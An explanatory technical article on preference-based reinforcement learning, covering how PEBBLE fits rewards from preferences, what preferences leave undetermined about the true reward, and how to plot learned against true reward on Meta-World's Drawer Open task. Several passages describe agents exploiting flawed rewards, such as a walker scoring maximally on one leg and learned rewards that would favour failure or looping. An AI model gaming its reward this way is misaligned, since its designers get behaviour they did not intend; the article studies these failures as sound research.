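# Checking learned rewards against the true reward in preference-based reinforcement learning

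## How a reward is learned from preferences, and why it is checked

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, by trial and error. After every action the agent receives a number called the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that lead to a higher total reward. Someone has to write the function that computes the reward, which can be difficult. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) mentions engineers who used accelerometers just to detect whether a robot had opened a door. A hand-written reward can also fail to capture what its designer wanted. When the same researchers trained a simulated two-legged walker on its benchmark's reward, the agent earned the maximum score while walking on one leg.

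Preference-based reinforcement learning uses a learned reward function instead of a hand-written one. A teacher watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network is fitted to many such judgements, and the agent trains on the reward it outputs. With 200 comparisons from a human teacher, a simulated walker learned to use both legs.

When the teacher is human, researchers can't measure exactly how well the fitted function captures what the teacher wanted, because no written version of the teacher's goal exists. They therefore do much of their testing in simulators that come with a hand-written reward. They hide this reward from the agent, and a program uses it to judge the clips. The hidden function is called the *true reward*, and the fitted one is called the *learned reward*. Researchers can compute both at the same moment of the same behaviour and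 compare them.

### Opening a drawer in Meta-World

Much of this work on robots uses Meta-World, a suite of 50 simulated tabletop tasks for a Sawyer robot arm. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) built the suite for research on learning many tasks at once. In one task, Drawer Open, the arm has to pull a drawer out to a target position.

At each time step the agent reads the *state*, here a list of 39 numbers that give the gripper's position and how far open it is, the drawer's position and orientation, the same measurements from the previous step, and the target. Some entries stay at zero when a task doesn't use them. The agent then chooses an *action*, which is a movement of the gripper in three dimensions and a torque for its fingers. The *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Running the policy for one episode, 500 steps in the experiments of Yu and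 colleagues, produces a *rollout*, the sequence of states and actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the rollout. Training usually discounts later rewards, so the return becomes $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ with $\gamma$ a little below 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

The true reward for Drawer Open has two halves:

$$R = 5\,\big[L(\text{handle to target}) + L(\text{gripper to handle})\big]$$

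The function $L$ equals 1 when a distance is within a small tolerance and falls off smoothly beyond it. The tolerance is 2 cm for the drawer and 1 cm for the gripper, whose horizontal distance counts three times. How fast $L$ falls depends on a length called the *margin*, which is 20 cm for the drawer and the starting distance for the gripper. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a paper on preference-based robot learning that writes out several of these rewards, gives $L$ as 0.1 at one margin past the tolerance. The curve is then $1/(1+9x^2)$, where $x$ is the distance past the tolerance divided by the margin. A reward like this is *dense*, meaning that nearly every movement changes it, so the agent gets guidance long before the drawer opens.

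Success is a separate matter. An episode of Drawer Open passes if the handle comes within 3 cm of its target, and the *success rate* is the share of episodes that pass. Yu and colleagues added this test because the value of the reward does not directly show how successful a policy is, and the formula bears them out. Suppose the gripper rests on the handle while the drawer stays 20 cm short of the target. The reward is then about 5.6 out of 10 at every step, and the episode fails. With the drawer 3.5 cm short the reward is about 9.8 and the episode still fails. (The reward functions have faults of their own, and they have changed several times since the suite appeared, as *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts.)

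### The training loop

After a warm-up, PEBBLE alternates between fitting a reward and training a policy. The method is old, but its loop is good to learn from because each part is simple and researchers still compare later methods with PEBBLE or borrow from it.

An untrained arm moves at random, so a teacher comparing two clips of it has little basis for preferring either. During the warm-up, the first 10,000 steps, the agent therefore receives a reward for novelty instead of for the task. This reward is the logarithm of the distance between the agent's current state and the $k$-th nearest state it has stored. It leads the agent to visit many different states, which gives the teacher more useful clips to compare.

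For Drawer Open, Lee and colleagues then held a feedback session every 4,800 steps and asked for 128 labels each time. Each query is a pair of *segments*, which are clips of 10 consecutive states and actions from the stored experience. The ideal query is the one whose answer would most improve the agent, but nobody can compute it because that would require averaging over everything the updated policy might do. PEBBLE instead draws a large batch of pairs at random and keeps those for which the current reward model's predicted preference is closest to fifty-fifty. An alternative is to keep the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. Both methods beat random choice on a four-legged walking task but made little difference on easy manipulation tasks such as closing a drawer.

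For each pair $(\sigma^0, \sigma^1)$ the teacher returns a label $y$: $(1,0)$ if the first segment is better, $(0,1)$ if the second is, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. To fit a reward to such labels, the method needs to turn rewards into a predicted preference. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $\hat r_\psi$ is the learned reward with network weights $\psi$, then

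$$P_\psi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

Put differently, the log-odds of preferring one segment equal the difference between the two summed rewards. If the second segment's sum is higher by 2, the model predicts that the teacher will prefer it 88% of the time. Training adjusts $\psi$ to reduce the cross-entropy between predictions and labels, averaged over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of all labelled pairs. With $p$ for the probability just defined and $y_0$, $y_1$ for the two entries of a label, the loss is

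$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \big(\,y_1 \ln p + y_0 \ln(1-p)\,\big)$$

In the example above, the pair contributes a loss of 0.13 if the teacher preferred the second segment and 2.13 if not, so confident errors add a large loss. The formula uses only the difference between the two sums, so adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction. That constant is one of several things about the true reward that the labels don't determine.

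PEBBLE's reward model is a small ensemble of three networks, each with three layers of 256 units. Their output passes through the tanh function, which limits it to between −1 and 1. Both the ensemble and the limit are meant to keep the fitting stable. The limit also matters for any later comparison with the true reward, because Meta-World's true reward runs from 0 to 10 and the learned reward cannot reproduce those values even when the fit is excellent.

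When the reward model changes, the rewards stored with past experience become out of date. This matters because the agent learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old transitions many times. An earlier method by Christiano and colleagues, from 2017, avoided the problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh data, but it needed far more data as a result. PEBBLE instead recomputes the reward of every stored transition after every session, which considerably improved performance on the four-legged walking task. SAC then updates the policy on the relabelled data, the new policy collects new experience, and the next session draws its segments from the enlarged store. The reward model's training data therefore depends on where earlier policies went, and those policies were trained to maximise earlier versions of the same learned reward.

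The core of this approach is still in use. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) proposes that a vision-language model act as the teacher and give feedback on lists instead of pairs. It compares this with two pairwise methods, in which such a model judges two images at a time. Both pairwise methods still use the Bradley-Terry loss, and the tests still run on Meta-World.

### Scripted teachers

PEBBLE allowed up to 50,000 labels for its two hardest manipulation tasks, one of which was Drawer Open, but used only 50 to 200 in its experiments with human teachers. The large experiments could use so many labels because a program, called a *scripted teacher*, provided them. It adds up the true reward over each segment and labels the segment with the larger sum as preferred. It responds immediately and makes no mistakes, and any laboratory can reproduce its labels. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*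 (2026) also generates its preference labels from a task reward that the agent cannot observe, and gives control and reproducibility as the reasons.

A teacher who never errs is a poor stand-in for a person, though. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around teachers with specific faults, adding one fault at a time to the perfect teacher so as to isolate its effect:

- *Mistake* flips the correct answer 10% of the time.
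- *Stoc* chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the true reward.
- *Myopic* gives more weight to the end of a clip, multiplying the reward by 0.9 for each step further back. In a 25-step segment the first step then counts about 8% as much as the last.
- *Skip* refuses to answer when neither segment earns enough true reward.
- *Equal* declares a tie when the two sums are close.

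The thresholds for Skip and Equal rise with the agent's average return, so a clip that was good enough early in training may not be good enough later.

PEBBLE did fairly well with the perfect teacher and with Skip and Equal, and on the four-legged walker it did better with those two than with the perfect teacher. It often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the teachers that give wrong answers. Stoc's error rate depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward goes up to 10 per step, two 25-step segments that differ by only 0.2 per step differ by 5 in total, and Stoc picks the better one more than 99% of the time. Almost all of its errors are on close pairs, whereas Mistake gets obvious pairs wrong as often as close ones.

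Lee and colleagues scored their results by the agent's behaviour. On the walking tasks, they divided the agent's average true return by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. On the manipulation tasks, they used the success rate.

### Judging a reward by its policy

The agent's score is an ambiguous test of the learned reward, although scoring the agent is a natural choice because people ultimately want a good policy. Good and bad scores are ambiguous for different reasons.

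If a robot arm never opens the drawer, the learned reward may be wrong. It may peak when the gripper touches the handle, so that pulling adds nothing. Or the learned reward may rise all the way to the open position, but SAC failed to find the pulling motion. The success rate is zero in both cases. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, use the term "rollout method" for training a policy on a learned reward and then examining what it does, and they call the second case a false negative of this method. More labels might fix a bad reward but would not help a policy that got stuck.

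Conversely, an agent can score well even if its learned reward is wrong. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent can reach three states, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. A learned reward that ranks them A, C, B still sends the agent to A, so no rollout will reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the worst of the three.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a similar case. An agent moved around a small grid towards a goal block, earning 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted a network directly to the true reward values, which is easier than learning from preferences. The network's output closely matched the true reward on transitions from that environment, but on hand-made scenes it was roughly 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was. The two rules agree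 in the training environment because the agent hides the block by standing on it. When the researchers added a second goal block, so that one always stayed in view, the network's outputs were badly wrong. Even so, policies trained on the learned reward there earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that this would not hold if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks when touched. An agent trained on the learned reward would then go straight to that object and earn a true return of zero.

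*OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, argues that a reward model can be inaccurate in regions of low return without harm, since the optimal policy does not go there, and that labelling those regions is wasted effort. This seems right as advice on which behaviour to label, but it assumes that the model still gives those regions low reward. If the learned reward is too high somewhere the true return is low, training will push the policy towards that region, and whether the policy gets there may depend on how long and how well it searches.

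In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues reported only the ambiguous kind of score: true returns for the walking tasks and success rates for the six manipulation tasks, averaged over ten runs. On all six manipulation tasks, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward. The learned rewards were evidently good enough for the arm to reach the success threshold in that simulator, but little more can be concluded from these results. Success rates are still commonly reported, for example in *PAWS* (2026) for Meta-World tasks including Drawer Open.

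When the true reward is known, a more direct test is to compute the learned and true rewards at every step, both for the rollout in which the arm failed and for one in which the drawer opens. If the true reward rises as the drawer slides out but the learned reward stays flat, the reward model is the likely cause of the failure. If both rise, the policy's training is the more likely cause.

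## What preferences can and cannot determine about the true reward

The learned and true rewards can differ at every step even when the reward model fits the labels perfectly. In *UBP2*, a planning method tested on Meta-World, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore aim for any member of an *equivalence class*, a set of reward functions that would all produce the same preferences, and don't claim to recover the true reward. To tell whether a mismatch is a fault, one has to know how large this class is. One can find out by supposing that labels are unlimited and seeing what they still leave undetermined about the reward.

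### Constants and scale

Suppose a teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model and answers the same query many thousands of times. The share of answers that favour the second segment approaches the probability $p$ that the teacher prefers it, and $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ equals the second segment's summed true reward minus the first's. Repeating this for every pair of segments gives all such differences, so the labels can reveal any change to the true reward except one that leaves all these differences the same.

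Adding the same constant to the reward of every step is one of these changes. If the agent can stand still in any state, it is the only one. Let $d$ be the learned reward minus the true reward at a given step. If both rewards give the same difference in total reward between any two segments of $H$ steps, $d$ must add up to the same total $C$ over every such segment. In a segment where the agent stands still throughout, each step contributes $C/H$. If the agent instead stands still for $H-1$ steps and then moves, the move must contribute the remaining $C/H$. This holds for any move from any state, so $d$ is $C/H$ at every step.

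In Yu and colleagues' Meta-World episodes, which always last 500 steps, adding a constant to the reward at every step does no harm because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. If an episode can end early, however, the constant can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot earns −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes it earn 1 per step until it arrives, so its best policy is never to arrive. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't distinguish the two rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, list episodes of varying length as one of three situations in which labels based on summed reward may fail to identify a reward with the right optimal policies.

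Comparing segments of different lengths would determine the constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with such comparisons, noisy Bradley-Terry labels determine the reward of every transition that can occur. A *transition* is one step, made up of a state, an action and the next state. In the paper's setting, the teacher can even compare a single transition with an empty segment, which gives that transition's reward directly. PEBBLE never makes such comparisons because its segments all have the same length.

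Scale depends on the noise. The Bradley-Terry formula used so far assumes that one extra unit of summed reward raises the log-odds by exactly one, but a teacher may be more or less erratic than that. The general version has a factor $\beta$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\Big(\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_t r(s^0_t,a^0_t)\Big)$$

The labels determine only the product of $\beta$ and $r$. If a teacher's $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model assumes 1, a perfect fit gives a learned reward a tenth the size of the true one. Skalse and colleagues treat $\beta$ as known, so in their theorem the labels do determine the reward's scale.

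If the teacher never errs, there is no noise from which to infer the scale of the true reward. Any positive multiple of the true reward orders the segments correctly, and larger multiples always give a lower training loss. In the earlier example, a correctly ordered pair with sums 2 apart contributed a loss of 0.13. Doubling the learned reward reduces this to 0.018, and tripling it reduces it to 0.002. The size of the learned reward therefore depends on when training stops and on any limit built into the network, such as PEBBLE's tanh. Scale does not change which policy has the highest return. However, soft actor-critic, the algorithm in PEBBLE, also gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions random, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the weight on randomness.

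Preferences also reveal the size of a reward difference only if the noise depends on that size. Mistake, the scripted teacher that flips 10% of its answers, produces log-odds of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ for every pair, whatever the difference between the true sums. Suppose three segments have true sums of 100, 99 and 10. A Bradley-Terry model can't place all three pairs 2.2 apart, because the two smaller gaps have to add up to the larger one. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best fit spaces the segments evenly, about 1.6 apart. The learned reward then has the right order, but the first gap, truly 1, equals the second, truly 89. Skalse and colleagues warn that Bradley-Terry noise carries information about size but many other kinds of error don't.

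### Potential shaping

Two rewards can also differ at almost every step and still have the same optimal policies. Let $\Phi$ be a function, called the *potential*, that assigns a number to each state, with zero for any state that ends the episode. *Potential shaping* replaces the reward $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the potential is high when the drawer is open, the agent gets a bonus for opening it and pays the bonus back if the drawer closes. Along an endless trajectory, all the added terms cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state. Since nothing the agent does can change where it started, the optimal policies stay the same, a result that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999.

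A segment stops before everything has cancelled. Without discounting, the sum over a segment that runs from $s_0$ to $s_n$ becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} R'(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel when the shaped rewards in a segment are added up, leaving only the difference between the potentials at its end and its start. For example, the arm might earn 100 in a segment where it holds the drawer open for 10 steps, and 95 in a segment where it pulls the drawer the last few centimetres. If the potential rises by 8 during the pull, the second sum becomes 103 while the first stays at 100. The teacher's preference would reverse, although the best policy is the same under both rewards. Segment labels can therefore reveal shaping, and a reward model fitted to enough of them should not contain any.

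Comparisons of whole episodes, however, cannot reveal shaping if all episodes share a starting potential and share a final potential, because shaping then adds the same amount to every sum. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for infinite discounted trajectories, where the discounted final potential goes to zero, so only the potentials of the starting states have to be equal. An undiscounted comparison of two 500-step episodes of Drawer Open doesn't meet the condition on final potentials if the drawer ends up open in one and shut in the other.

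Most implementations mix discounted and undiscounted sums. PEBBLE adds up the rewards in a segment without discounting, but its agent discounts. Shaping with $\gamma = 0.99$ then changes the segment's sum by $\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$ minus 1% of the sum of the potentials of all the states the agent enters. Preferences can therefore reveal the shaping even when a segment ends in the state where it began.

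Some shaping is nevertheless hard to detect with a realistic number of labels. Suppose the potential is 5 in a single state and zero elsewhere. As the agent passes through that state, the learned reward is 5 too high on one step and (without discounting) 5 too low on the next. Of the eleven 10-step segments of the rollout that include at least one of these steps, nine include both, so the errors cancel and the sums are correct. Only the other two would expose the error. With 50-step segments, only two out of 51 would. A plot of individual steps can therefore contain sharp spikes that hardly any of the labels provide evidence about.

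### Monotone transforms

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), whose method *LEMUR* learns a separate reward for each of several teachers with conflicting aims, make a much stronger claim about what preferences leave open. They write that preference-based rewards are "identifiable only up to a positive monotone transform". On this view, any function that preserves the order of the individual steps' rewards would fit the labels equally well. They give this as their reason for using a rank correlation over states as their main measure of agreement.

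For segments longer than one step, the claim is false in general. Consider two segments of two steps each:

| Segment | Rewards | Sum | Squared rewards | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 10 | 10 | 0, 100 | 100 |
| B | 6, 6 | 12 | 36, 36 | 72 |

Squaring preserves the order of non-negative rewards, so the squared reward has a perfect rank correlation with the original at every step. But a teacher who judges by the original reward prefers B, while the squared reward ranks A higher. If an agent could choose only between A and B, training on the squared reward would also produce the wrong policy.

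The claim is correct for single-step segments labelled without errors, because there are then no sums to compare. Adikari and colleagues use one-step segments in one experiment, but their default is 50 steps. Longer segments reveal much more about the reward. Suppose each step is worth 0, $x$ or 10 and that segments can combine such steps freely. A ten-step segment with every step worth $x$ sums to $10x$, and one with $m$ steps worth 10 and the rest worth 0 sums to $10m$. An error-free teacher's choice between the two therefore shows whether $x$ is greater than $m$. Trying every $m$ determines $x$ to within one unit, and 50-step segments determine it to within 0.2. If the true $x$ is 6, squaring the reward and rescaling it to run from 0 to 10 would change $x$ to 3.6, which is inconsistent with the labels.

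How precisely error-free labels determine the reward depends on which segments the environment allows. Skalse and colleagues give lower and upper limits on the remaining ambiguity for segments of any length. At a minimum, the labels leave the reward's scale undetermined. At most, they leave the reward undetermined up to a monotone transform that keeps zero at zero, apart from the rewards of impossible transitions. Some environments reach the lower limit and others reach the upper one, so the claim in *LEMUR* describes the worst case rather than the general one.

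Their results for unlimited labels are easiest to compare side by side:

| What the teacher compares | Noisy Bradley-Terry labels leave open | Error-free labels leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions | The same, plus the scale and in some environments other monotone transforms |
| Whole trajectories from a starting state | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards of unreachable transitions | At least the same, plus the scale; the full extent is unknown |

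A teacher who makes mistakes provides more information than one who doesn't, because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two total rewards are, while a perfect teacher gives only their order. When outcomes depend on chance, the order may not be enough to determine the best action. Suppose one action leads to a total reward of 4 for certain, and another leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability. The second action is worth 5 on average, so it is better. If the certain reward were 6 instead of 4, the three outcomes would keep their order, but the first action would be better. This is why Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment, while error-free ones sometimes aren't.

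These theorems assume a finite number of states, unlimited data and a teacher who behaves exactly as modeled. They also don't determine the reward for anything that can't happen in the training environment. For example, when Michaud and colleagues added a second goal block to their grid world, the reward model had to score scenes that could not have arisen in training.

Some undetermined quantities aren't worth determining, though. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) let the designer choose which differences between rewards matter, such as differences in how they rank trajectories. Their method then selects queries that reduce those differences and doesn't use labels to resolve the others.

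### When people judge by regret

Everything so far assumes that the teacher adds up the reward within each segment. Scripted teachers such as PEBBLE's are programmed to do this, but people may not. Knox and colleagues (2022) describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, just before the crash, and another of a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum because the car has lost no reward yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

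Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, meaning how much a segment's decisions cost compared with the best possible ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return available from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the expected return from taking action $a$ there and acting optimally afterwards. The difference is the *optimal advantage*, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is the sum of $-A^*$ over its steps. When outcomes don't depend on chance and rewards aren't discounted, this becomes

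$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

Unlike the sum of rewards, the regret formula depends on where the segment leaves the agent. Suppose the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. The rewards in any two-step segment before the goal then sum to −2. If the agent walks towards the goal, its regret is 0. If it walks away, its regret is 4, two for the wasted steps and two for the steps back.

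Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. This is decent evidence against the usual assumption that people compare summed reward, but good moves are easy to recognise in a grid world. They acknowledge that the regret model assumes people can tell optimal from suboptimal behaviour, which will be less true when they have little expertise. Judging whether a robot's grip on a handle is the best available may be such a case.

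The regret model has the same form as Bradley-Terry, with $A^*$ in place of the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that, as a result, if people judge by regret and a researcher fits the usual reward-based model, the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which the researcher then mistakes for a reward.

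Suppose an episode lasts three steps and the best policy earns 2, 6 and 10 as a robot arm opens a drawer. The highest return still achievable is 18 at the start, then 16, 10 and 0 after each step. The advantages along this rollout are $2+16-18$, $6+10-16$ and $10+0-10$, which are all zero, so the fitted function stays flat while the true reward rises from 2 to 10. If the arm instead hesitates on its first step and earns 2, it can earn at most 2 and 6 in the remaining two steps, so the hesitation has an advantage of $2+8-18=-8$. The fitted function drops at that step, even though the true reward there is still 2.

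Training on the exact advantage preserves the set of optimal policies, as Knox and colleagues prove, because the calculation above is potential shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. It also makes the problem easier, since the agent only has to choose the action with the highest advantage in each state. A fitted approximation is less safe. The best action in each state should have an advantage of exactly zero, but labels on equal-length segments do not determine the additive constant, so the whole function may lie above zero. In a task without a fixed length, the agent could then collect reward by repeating a loop. Knox and colleagues find that the harm from such errors depends on how much total reward a loop can yield.

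### Expected mismatches and errors

When a scripted teacher compares segments by their summed true reward, the learned reward can differ from the true reward by a constant and a positive factor without being wrong. If the teacher never errs, the relation between the two rewards can also be somewhat nonlinear, as long as the order of the segments stays the same. Brief spikes that cancel within a few steps are errors, but some are to be expected because so few labels provide evidence about them.

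If the learned reward reverses the order of two segments that the teacher can distinguish, that is an error, whatever the cause. Shaping is also an error, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged and some distance measures deliberately ignore it. If the learned reward stays flat while the true reward rises along a successful rollout, the model has failed to learn information that the scripted teacher's labels contain.

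With a human teacher, the same flat curve could mean that the model has learned the person's judgements well. A rollout with a clear mistake helps distinguish the two cases. If the arm lets go of the handle halfway, an advantage function should drop at that step, while a reward model that has learned nothing would probably stay flat.

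## Plotting learned and true reward along a rollout

The simplest way to see where the learned and true rewards differ is to run the arm through an episode and plot both against time. The plot can show details that an average would hide, such as a learned reward that stops rising just as the drawer starts to move. How the plot looks also depends on several choices, some of which can make a bad learned reward look good.

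### The procedure

1. Choose a policy and a *checkpoint* of the reward model, which is a saved copy of its weights, and freeze both. PEBBLE's reward model changes after every feedback session, so note the checkpoint's training step beside the curve. (The choice of policy matters as well, because agreement on one policy's rollouts may not carry over to another's.)
2. Run the policy for a full episode and store the state, the action, the true reward and the success flag at every step. If the reward model reads camera images, store those too. The simulator returns the true reward after the action, so pair it with the state before that action. Otherwise one curve may lag a step behind the other.
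3. Feed the stored states and actions to the frozen reward model. Don't reuse the learned rewards logged during the run, because earlier checkpoints may have produced them. If the model is an ensemble, average its outputs but keep the individual ones. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the mean as the learned reward and the standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty. Its method also adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the agent's reward to encourage exploration. That bonus doesn't belong in the curve, since it isn't an estimate of the true reward.
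4. Put the two rewards on a common scale, and print their original ranges on the plot.
5. Plot both against the time step and mark the stages of the task. For Drawer Open, useful marks are the steps at which the gripper reaches the handle, the drawer starts to move and the handle comes within 3 cm of its target. Take them from the positions in the state and not from either reward. In Button Press, another Meta-World task, the true reward combines a term for being close to the button with a term for pressing it, as *Residual Reward Models* describes. Marking the moment of contact therefore helps to show which term the learned reward has missed.
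6. Repeat this on several failed, partly successful and successful rollouts, using the same scale for all of them. Policies saved at different points in training can supply the rollouts. Another source is the hand-written controller that Meta-World provides for each task, with random noise added to its actions. *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* (2023) collected its training data this way, at three levels of noise.

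### A five-step example

Suppose an episode of drawer opening lasts only five steps, with the rewards below. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short. (Under the real formula, the reward is already well above 2 when the gripper holds the handle.)

| Step | Stage | True reward | Learned reward | True, scaled | Learned, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm at its starting position | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
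| 2 | Gripper near the handle | 1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | Gripper on the handle | 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 4 | Drawer half open | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 5 | Drawer open | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns use *min-max scaling*, which moves the lowest value of a curve to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

The learned reward runs from −0.8 to 0.9, a range of 1.7. At step 4 its scaled value is therefore $(0.5+0.8)/1.7 = 0.76$.

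Both curves rise at every step, so they put the five steps in the same order. They differ in shape. Half of the true reward's rise comes in the last step, when the drawer opens fully, but less than a quarter of the learned reward's rise does. (The tanh limit on the network's output is one possible cause, as it flattens values near 1.)

This difference in shape can affect what the agent does when it has to give up reward now to get more later. Suppose the arm has pulled the drawer half open but can't pull it further because its grip is poor. It can stay there, or it can spend 10 steps getting a better grip, at the reward of step 3, and then hold the drawer fully open for the remaining $m$ steps. Without discounting, getting a better grip loses $10 \times 3 = 30$ in true reward and then gains $5m$, so it is worthwhile if $m$ is more than 6. Under the learned reward, it loses $10 \times 0.7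 = 7$ and gains $0.4m$, so $m$ has to be more than 17. In a 500-step episode, the same choice would nearly always be better under both rewards, but in a short episode it might not be.

### What scaling can hide

Min-max scaling stretches every curve to the same height, however flat it was. Suppose a second reward model gives the five steps rewards of 0.5000, 0.5012, 0.5035, 0.5076 and 0.5100. After scaling, its curve is the same as the one in the table, although its unscaled rewards span only 0.01.

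The second model's small scale suggests that it has barely fitted its labels, although a small scale is harmless in itself. Suppose the drawer stays open for ten steps in one segment, and the arm stays at its starting position for ten steps in another. A scripted teacher that makes no mistakes would always prefer the open drawer. The second model's summed rewards for the two segments differ by 0.1, so under the Bradley-Terry formula it gives that preference a probability of only 52.5%. The first model's sums differ by 17, so it gives the same preference a probability of almost 100%. A range of 0.01 may also be smaller than the disagreement between the networks in the ensemble, in which case the shape of the curve could be due to chance. Printing the original range and plotting each network's output would reveal both problems.

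If a reward is constant, its range is zero and the formula divides by zero. *RL-VLM-F* (2024), which trains reward models on a vision-language model's judgements of images, includes a baseline in which that model scores each image from 0 to 1. On Drawer Open, for example, the baseline's learned reward stayed at zero along the whole trajectory, probably because most of the scores it was trained on were zero.

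A single extreme value can instead make a useful slope elsewhere in the rollout look flat. If the learned reward stays between 0.1 and 0.2 except for one spike to 0.9, scaling squeezes the rest of the curve into the bottom eighth of the plot.

The most misleading choice is to scale each rollout separately. In a simplified example of a failed rollout, the gripper slips off the handle and moves back through the air as if it were pulling. The true rewards are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2, and the learned rewards are −0.8, −0.6, −0.2, 0.6 and 0.95. When this rollout is scaled on its own, both curves climb to 1 and look roughly consistent at the end of the episode. But the final learned reward is higher than the 0.9 given for an open drawer, so training on it would favour the failure. Scaling each reward across both rollouts makes the error obvious, because the true reward then ends at 0.2 in the failed rollout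 while the learned reward ends at 1.

Fixed axis ranges also keep rollouts comparable. *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* rescales Meta-World's true rewards by their limits of 0 and 10, and a researcher could likewise plot a tanh output from −1 to 1. On those axes the nearly flat reward above would take up 0.5% of the height. A good reward model can use only part of its possible range, so a low curve on fixed axes warrants a closer look but doesn't prove a fault.

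A researcher can also fit a straight line that converts learned rewards into true ones. In the five-step example, the least-squares fit multiplies the learned reward by 5.36 and adds 3.81. This gives −0.5, 0.6, 2.7, 6.5 and 8.6, compared with true rewards of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The fit uses all the points, not just the two extremes, and leaves the errors in units of true reward. The multiplier has to be positive. If the learned reward fell whenever the true reward rose, an unrestricted fit would have a negative multiplier, which would flip the curve and hide the disagreement.

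### Why one rollout is weak evidence

A plot of a 500-step episode provides far fewer than 500 independent checks of the learned reward, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical and a successful rollout contains only a few distinct events. Most quantities also change together during the rollout. The gripper moves towards the handle and then back towards the arm's base, and the drawer follows. A reward model that had learned only to track the gripper could therefore produce a convincing curve. It would produce much the same curve in the failed rollout above, where the gripper makes the same movement without the drawer.

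Expert rollouts are nevertheless a common choice. *RL-VLM-F* plots learned rewards along an expert trajectory for each of three Meta-World tasks, with both curves scaled to run from 0 to 1. By the paper's standard, an ideal learned reward should increase with the time step as the task progresses, but a reward that tracked only elapsed time would also meet this standard. The learned rewards were noisy, with many local minima, but in two of the three tasks they were highest where progress was greatest, and policies trained on them succeeded.

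Those plots also compare the learned reward with a quantity other than the benchmark's true reward. For Drawer Open, that quantity is the distance the drawer has moved, which stays at zero while the gripper approaches the handle. The plot therefore can't show whether the learned reward would guide the gripper there. The reward model couldn't have learned to guide the gripper from its images anyway, because the researchers had made the robot invisible in them.

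*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also plots rewards along expert trajectories. Its reward model learns from a vision-language model's ratings, whereas *RL-VLM-F* uses comparisons. On three Meta-World tasks, both learned rewards rose as the task progressed, and the one learned from ratings was much less noisy. The plots compare noise fairly, but successful rollouts barely test whether either reward scores failure correctly.

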